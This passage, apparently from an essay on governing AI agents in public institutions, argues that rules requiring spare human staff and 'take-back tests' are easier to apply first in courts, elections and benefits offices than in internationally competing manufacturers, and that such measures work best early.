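International competition makes such rules much harder to apply to a manufacturer than to a court. If Germany required bearing buyers to keep spare staff, foreign rivals could undercut them. Courts, elections and benefits offices don't lose customers to another country when they work more slowly, so governments could begin there without waiting for a treaty. On timing, Ruan expects institutions for agents to work best if people design them before patterns of behaviour harden. Take-back tests probably also work best early, because they are easier to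 run while the people who used to do the work are still on the staff.
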